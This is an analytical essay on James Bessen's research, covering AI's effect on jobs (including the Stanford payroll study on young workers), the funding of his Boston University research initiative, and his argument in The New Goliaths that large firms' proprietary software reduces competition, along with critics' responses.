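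In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen expected AI to eliminate jobs in some occupations and create them in others over the next ten or twenty years, without necessarily causing unemployment overall. After that, he thought cheaper services might satisfy demand, as happened with cloth, and AI might completely replace people in many more occupations, where greater demand would not preserve jobs. He considered complete replacement rare so far. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 census, he found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 was largely due to automation. The chapter came out of a 2017 conference, so the first ten years of his forecast have almost passed.

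*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against an easy transition. The three Stanford economists used records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, through June 2026, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The declines came mainly from firms hiring fewer beginners, not from dismissals, and were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves.

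Fortune (2026) reported that critics have blamed higher interest rates, overhiring by technology firms and the aftermath of the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and that it remained when they left out technology firms. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, points to other research that found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. But the gap shrinks when the three economists account for education, some of the differences predate ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. The economists do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

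Brynjolfsson and colleagues' overall figures are close to what Bessen would expect. Employment in their sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. This is only a loose test of his demand model, because the study groups people by occupation rather than industry and does not measure whether AI lowered prices or how much more customers bought. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that higher productivity could raise or lower employment, depending on the elasticity of demand.

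The age gap is a more direct challenge to how Bessen models an occupation. In his study of the 317 occupations, he assumed that workers in the same occupation were interchangeable, once skill was taken into account. If so, AI should not reduce demand for beginners while leaving their experienced colleagues unaffected. The Stanford economists suggest that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks and written procedures more easily than knowledge gained through practice. An average for the whole occupation would hide the difference between beginners and experienced workers.

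Bessen's assumption that automation stays partial is also less safe than it was. In the chapter, he based it on AI failing badly at many things people do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a set of software engineering problems on which AI's score rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since.

The same results support *Learning by Doing* in that experience seems to have kept its value, as Bessen would predict. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that depend on experience. But the results also make the book's remedy harder to carry out. People gain experience by being hired as beginners, and a firm that can give a beginner's work to AI has less reason to pay for the learning. The Lowell mills, by contrast, accepted more than a year of reduced output while their weavers learned to run a third loom, because by then weavers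 stayed long enough to repay the cost.

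## The research initiative and the argument about large firms' software

Bessen's three co-authors in the Netherlands are affiliates of the Technology & Policy Research Initiative (TPRI), which he and Michael Meurer founded at Boston University School of Law in 2017. The school announced the launch in June in *BU Law School Research Initiative to Focus on Technology's Impact* (2017), but TPRI's *About* page (2017) had existed since April. Bessen said he helped found it because AI was causing widespread concern and policymakers needed evidence about its actual economic effects.

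The university's law school and its Questrom School of Business now run TPRI jointly. Unlike Research on Innovation, TPRI has a staff, and its *People* page lists about fifty names. Most are professors at the two schools or economists with posts elsewhere, such as David Autor of MIT, and a few are postdoctoral researchers. They study innovation policy, technology in the workplace, and how easily new firms can enter a market and compete.

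Foundations and companies pay for much of this work. Bessen's CV lists gifts from the Charles Koch Foundation between 2017 and 2020 and one from Google.org in 2018. The Kauffman Foundation supported research on how information technology affects entrepreneurship and industry structure (2018–21), and Schmidt Futures funded a project on the slow diffusion of information technology (2019). The Sloan Foundation made one grant for work on startups and the labor market (2022–24) and another on intangible investment (2023–25). The Smith Richardson Foundation contributed in 2022–23, and TPRI's *Past and Current Funders* also lists the Innovators Network Foundation.

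In *Does Software Actually Slow Innovation?*, an episode of the podcast Capitalisn't, the economist Luigi Zingales asked Bessen whether money from Google and Koch had influenced his research. Bessen said it had not significantly influenced his work, and that one funder "doesn't talk to me anymore". He thought it more likely that funders choose researchers whose work they already like, and he called that a valid concern. Google has an obvious interest in his view that breaking up large technology firms is the wrong remedy, but less to gain from his proposal that they share their software and data.

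### Competing on complexity

When Bessen saw that the top firms in most industries were gaining market share, he suspected that software like Bestinfo's, which had let retailers tailor their advertising, was part of the reason. He made this argument in *The New Goliaths* (2022). The book is about proprietary software, by which he means the systems that firms build or commission for their own operations, along with the accompanying data and organization. The code itself may be public if the data are not.

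In *Why Disruptive Innovation Has Declined Since 2000* (2022), an article adapted from the book, Bessen uses retailing to explain how such systems work. A store cannot be sure how good a new product is until it has stocked it and seen whether customers buy it or return it. An independent shop must pay for all of this learning itself, so it either keeps its selection small or sells goods of uncertain quality. A chain can share what it learns among all its stores, but it does so by standardizing, and managers at headquarters are slow to notice that customers in one town want something different. Bessen compares this to Friedrich Hayek's objection to socialist planning, that no central office can gather all the knowledge scattered among people on the spot.

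Walmart's information systems reduced the conflict between scale and local knowledge. Its store managers could adjust their stock to local demand while headquarters monitored the results, and the stores shared information about new products. Logistics software got different goods to different stores quickly. Well-designed software is modular, so handling one more product costs little. In *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation* (2023), Bessen writes that Walmart manages more than 100,000 items per store, far more than a traditional department store, and that its systems helped it overtake Sears and Kmart in the 1990s.

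A competitor would have to reproduce the code, the data and the way of working all at once. In older industries, technology spread when its owners licensed it or when employees left to start rival firms, as some did at Fairchild Semiconductor. Bessen thinks both now happen less. A firm that wins customers by being different has little reason to license the technology that sets it apart. Noncompete agreements and stronger trade-secret law keep employees from taking their knowledge elsewhere, and unclear software patents also make it harder for technology to spread. As diffusion slows, efficient small firms grow more slowly and fewer of them overtake the leaders.

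The retail example does more to explain how a firm wins a market with software than how it keeps one. Walmart was the challenger when it overtook Sears, and Amazon later built a system that handles a selection roughly ten times as large. Bessen's claim that leading firms have become less likely to be displaced therefore depends on the statistics.

### The evidence

Firms outside the software business spent $239 billion on proprietary software in 2019, up 74 percent from a decade earlier and up from $19 billion in 1985. The largest firms account for most of the spending. Since 2000, the top four firms in each industry have increased their stock of self-developed software eightfold, and their investment has doubled relative to that of the firms ranked fifth to eighth. Bessen calls an industry software-intensive if it employs more than 5,000 software developers or if developers make up over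 2 percent of its workforce. By this definition, 45 percent of industries, with 71 percent of revenue, are software-intensive. He leaves out industries that mainly sell software.

Dominant firms can afford more software, so a correlation between software use and industry concentration is weak evidence that one causes the other. In *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (2020), Bessen tried to separate cause from effect with instrumental variables. This method uses only the differences in technology use that can be traced to an outside factor that should not affect concentration in any other way. He found that proprietary systems accounted for most of the rise in American industry concentration since 1980, and that the top four firms benefited disproportionately. The estimate depends on the assumption about the outside factor, which nobody can fully test.

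The top four firms' market share has risen moderately since the 1980s, by 4 to 5 percent in most sectors, according to Bessen. In banking, it rose from 14 percent in 1997 to 20 percent by the time of his 2023 article.

With Erich Denk, Joowon Kim and Cesare Righi, Bessen measured how often one of an industry's four largest firms by sales drops out of the top four within four years. The chance fell from over 20 percent in the late 1990s to around 10 percent. In *Declining Industrial Disruption* (2021), they considered mergers, economies of scale, research spending, lobbying, and investment in software and other intangibles as explanations. The gap between the top firms and the next tier grew enormously in software and other intangible investment, but did not change at the right time to explain the decline on any of the other measures. They conclude that investment in software and other intangibles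 can explain most of the decline and that the link appears to be causal. They are more careful in the working paper's abstract, writing that software investment is "distinctly associated" with greater persistence and contributed substantially to the decline.

The chance of losing a top place has halved, but from an unusual peak. Turnover rose until about 2000. Kevin Michel, in a summary for the innovation-policy organization SSTI, notes that among the top 100 firms it then fell to lows last seen in the 1970s. Large firms were about as secure in the 1970s, when they spent very little on software, so something else must be able to produce the same stability.

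Bessen links the decline in turnover to the wider economy through the slower growth of productive firms. Since 2000, a firm with a given level of productivity has grown only half as fast, on average, as an equally productive firm did in the 1980s and 1990s. Researchers using US Census data attribute perhaps a third of the slowdown in productivity growth to this change. The timing is a slight problem for Bessen's explanation, because software's effect on productivity growth would have taken several years to appear. Turnover began to fall around 2000, but according to the figures in his book, output per worker still grew by 2.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2007 before slowing to 1.4 percent.

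Bessen's example of a startup that stopped growing is Nuance Communications, whose speech recognition technology Apple used in the first version of Siri. Nuance's sales grew by an average of 27 percent a year for almost a decade and reached $1.7 billion in 2013. Then Apple, Amazon and Google, which had far more data and customers, developed their own systems. Amazon alone had more than 10,000 engineers working on its voice assistant, Alexa. Nuance's revenue in 2019 was about the same as in 2013, and Microsoft bought the company in 2021. But Alexa is a consumer product, and the case looks more like ordinary competition from richer firms than like Walmart's use of its inventory system. The large firms also did not deter new startups. Bessen reports that the rate at which startups enter speech recognition and language processing has quadrupled since 2005.

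Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang similarly conclude in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (2023) that investment in information technology is one of the main reasons firms have grown larger and markets more concentrated. They emphasize that technology helps large firms replicate their operations in new places and industries, while Bessen emphasizes variety and customization. Xiupeng Wang has since become Bessen's co-author.

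### Opening up the systems

Bessen would like the large firms to "unbundle", that is, sell or license parts of their systems to others. He doesn't want to break the firms up, because their systems provide things customers want. He also doubts that laxer merger control caused the problem, since dominant firms have been acquiring other companies at a lower rate than in the late 1990s.

His main precedent is IBM, which began selling software separately from its computers in 1969. Its executives had studied the idea but acted only when threatened with an antitrust case. The separation led to an independent software industry. IBM ended with a smaller share of a much larger market and, by Bessen's account, did far better than it would have otherwise. Amazon acted without such pressure. It turned the computing infrastructure it had built to run huge websites quickly into Amazon Web Services, which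 rents computing power to anyone from a one-person business to the retailer Target. Bessen cites research finding that cloud services help productive young firms grow, though he grants that small customers may become locked in to one provider.

If firms won't open up voluntarily, he suggests that courts and antitrust agencies could order them to license code, release important data or let other companies' software connect to their systems. He also favors making it easier for employees to change jobs. Asked in Boston University School of Law's *Democratizing Data* how he would persuade reluctant firms, he answered that government should encourage them without micromanaging, and that once one big bank opens up, the others may follow.

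Zingales thought this too mild. He pointed out that IBM unbundled under legal pressure, so the lesson is to force firms rather than nudge them. As with automation and jobs, the outcome depends on the elasticity of demand, and where that is low, a firm has no reason to unbundle voluntarily. Zingales also warned that companies that come to depend on Amazon may benefit at first but suffer badly later.

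The Amazon example has a further difficulty. Bessen himself says that large firms' systems are hard to imitate even when some components are available in the cloud, because the advantage comes from combining them. A small retailer that rents Amazon's servers doesn't get Amazon's knowledge of what customers buy. The cloud has lowered one barrier for startups, but probably not the main one the book discusses.

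Ben Evans, a competition-law researcher, reviewed the book favorably in SCL's *Book Review* (2023) but found its proposals too general and mostly not new. Bessen had already told Zingales that he could confidently recommend only "broad general directions" and that the details would take years. A user's data on a social network, for instance, are tied to information about the user's friends, so the company cannot simply hand the data over on a disc.

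### Objections

Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, expects other firms to catch up with the leaders. Bessen disagrees, citing a growing productivity gap between the largest firms and the rest across developed countries. But the slow learning Bessen found at Lowell gives Atkinson some support, because productivity statistics do not separate that kind of delay from the one Bessen blames on large firms.

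Atkinson also disputes that concentration has risen. In *No, Monopoly Has Not Grown* (2021), Atkinson and Filipe Lage de Sousa report from Census data that only 4 percent of American industries are highly concentrated, and that the share with low concentration grew by around 25 percent between 2002 and 2017. The New York Journal of Books' review of *The New Goliaths* raises the same objection. It adds that Bessen relies on studies of very broad industries, such as food products, when narrower ones, such as tortilla manufacturing, show virtually no increase in concentration over those years.

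Part of the disagreement is about dates, since Bessen measures concentration from 1980 or 1997. But top firms' investment in software began to rise sharply around 2000, so if concentration was flat from 2002, his explanation for rising concentration is in doubt. The finding on turnover would be less affected, because four firms can hold the same share of a market for twenty years while becoming much harder to displace.

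The same reviewer complains that Bessen offers a "unified field theory" in which one cause explains nearly everything. The book does connect proprietary software with income inequality, the 2008 financial crisis and Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and kept pollution low only during them. But Bessen acknowledges in his 2023 article that other things, such as difficulty in hiring, also hold startups back, and he and his co-authors tested rival explanations for the decline in turnover. The complaint is therefore fairer as a criticism of the book's wider claims than of its central research.

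The reviewer also questions whether software is the cause, arguing that most companies buy standard systems and that the best companies stand out by how well they run their business. Zingales suggested that large firms may simply have become quicker to adapt, as when Facebook copied features from Snapchat. Bessen replied that copying is harder in most technologies than in social media, and that many small firms have patents or other protection and still fail to grow. He admitted that how often large firms take over other people's ideas was an empirical question. Because he counts organization as part of proprietary software, it is hard to say what evidence would distinguish his explanation from one based on better management.

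Defenders of intellectual property object mainly to the remedy. The New York Journal of Books reviewer asks why a firm would spend heavily on a complex system if it then had to share it with competitors. *Software Ownership is Killing Innovation*, published on IPWatchdog, a website that favors strong patents, likens restrictions on software ownership to eminent domain, the government's power to take private property. It also argues that small companies need patents more because they lack large companies' brands, capital and customers. On this view, clearer patents would spread technology through ordinary licensing.

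Bessen agrees that policy must not discourage firms from developing the systems. But he thinks the law has come to favor owners too much, and notes that IBM and Amazon both made large profits by opening up. Those two cases do not answer the objection for a firm that would lose money by sharing. The argument for clearer patents, however, mostly does not apply to the systems he has in mind. Their owners rely on secrecy, data and complexity, and a competitor could license every patent Walmart holds and still be unable to run its stores.

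Bessen, Denk and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the overall effect of large firms' use of software on society was unclear, since dominant firms may also give customers better products. This was more cautious than the claim in the book's subtitle that large firms use software to "kill innovation".

### Later research

Some of Bessen's later papers test parts of this argument. With Robert Seamans, Stephen Michael Impink and Lydia Reichensperger, he surveyed startups that make AI products and found that those with their own training data were more likely to obtain venture capital. This supports his view that data are a competitive advantage, but it also suggests that compulsory sharing could deprive startups of an asset that attracts investors. In a second paper from the survey, Bessen, Impink and Seamans reported that more than half of the startups had adopted ethical principles for AI, and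 that some had dropped training data or turned down business to follow them.

Jennifer Hunt, Iain Cockburn and Bessen (2024) found that advertisements for jobs requiring AI skills grew more slowly in places farther from the early centers of AI research. Bessen had argued that other technical knowledge spreads partly through people, and the same seems true of AI, even though its research is largely published.

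He has also studied laws that ban employers from asking applicants about their past pay. An employer that bases its offer on an applicant's previous salary can carry past discrimination into the new job. Bessen, Erich Denk and Chen Meng found that after states passed these bans, employers advertised wages more often and people who changed jobs earned more, especially women and nonwhite workers. The paper appeared in 2024 in the journal of the Society for the Study of Economic Inequality. Bessen's CV lists the society's 2025 Atkinson Prize without naming the winning work, but this paper is the most likely winner.

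Two working papers from 2025 use confidential Census data to look again at large firms. In *The Intangible Divide*, Bessen and Xiupeng Wang found that a few hundred firms account for almost all the growth in investment in software, research and advertising. Most other firms, including most large ones, invest little in software or research. Firms also invest less when their rivals invest more. One firm's new technology can make a rival's obsolete, which lowers the rival's expected return.

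Yoshiki Ando, Bessen and Wang then examined research spending in manufacturing in *The Rising Returns to R&D*. They found that the return on research had risen sharply, contrary to some economists' view that productivity growth is slow because ideas are becoming harder to find. But the results of research also lost their value sooner, as competitors overtook them. These findings only partly fit *The New Goliaths*. They support Bessen's view that the supply of new ideas is healthy and that the trouble comes later, but they also point to more technological rivalry, at least in manufacturing, than one would expect if the leading firms had protected themselves from challenge.
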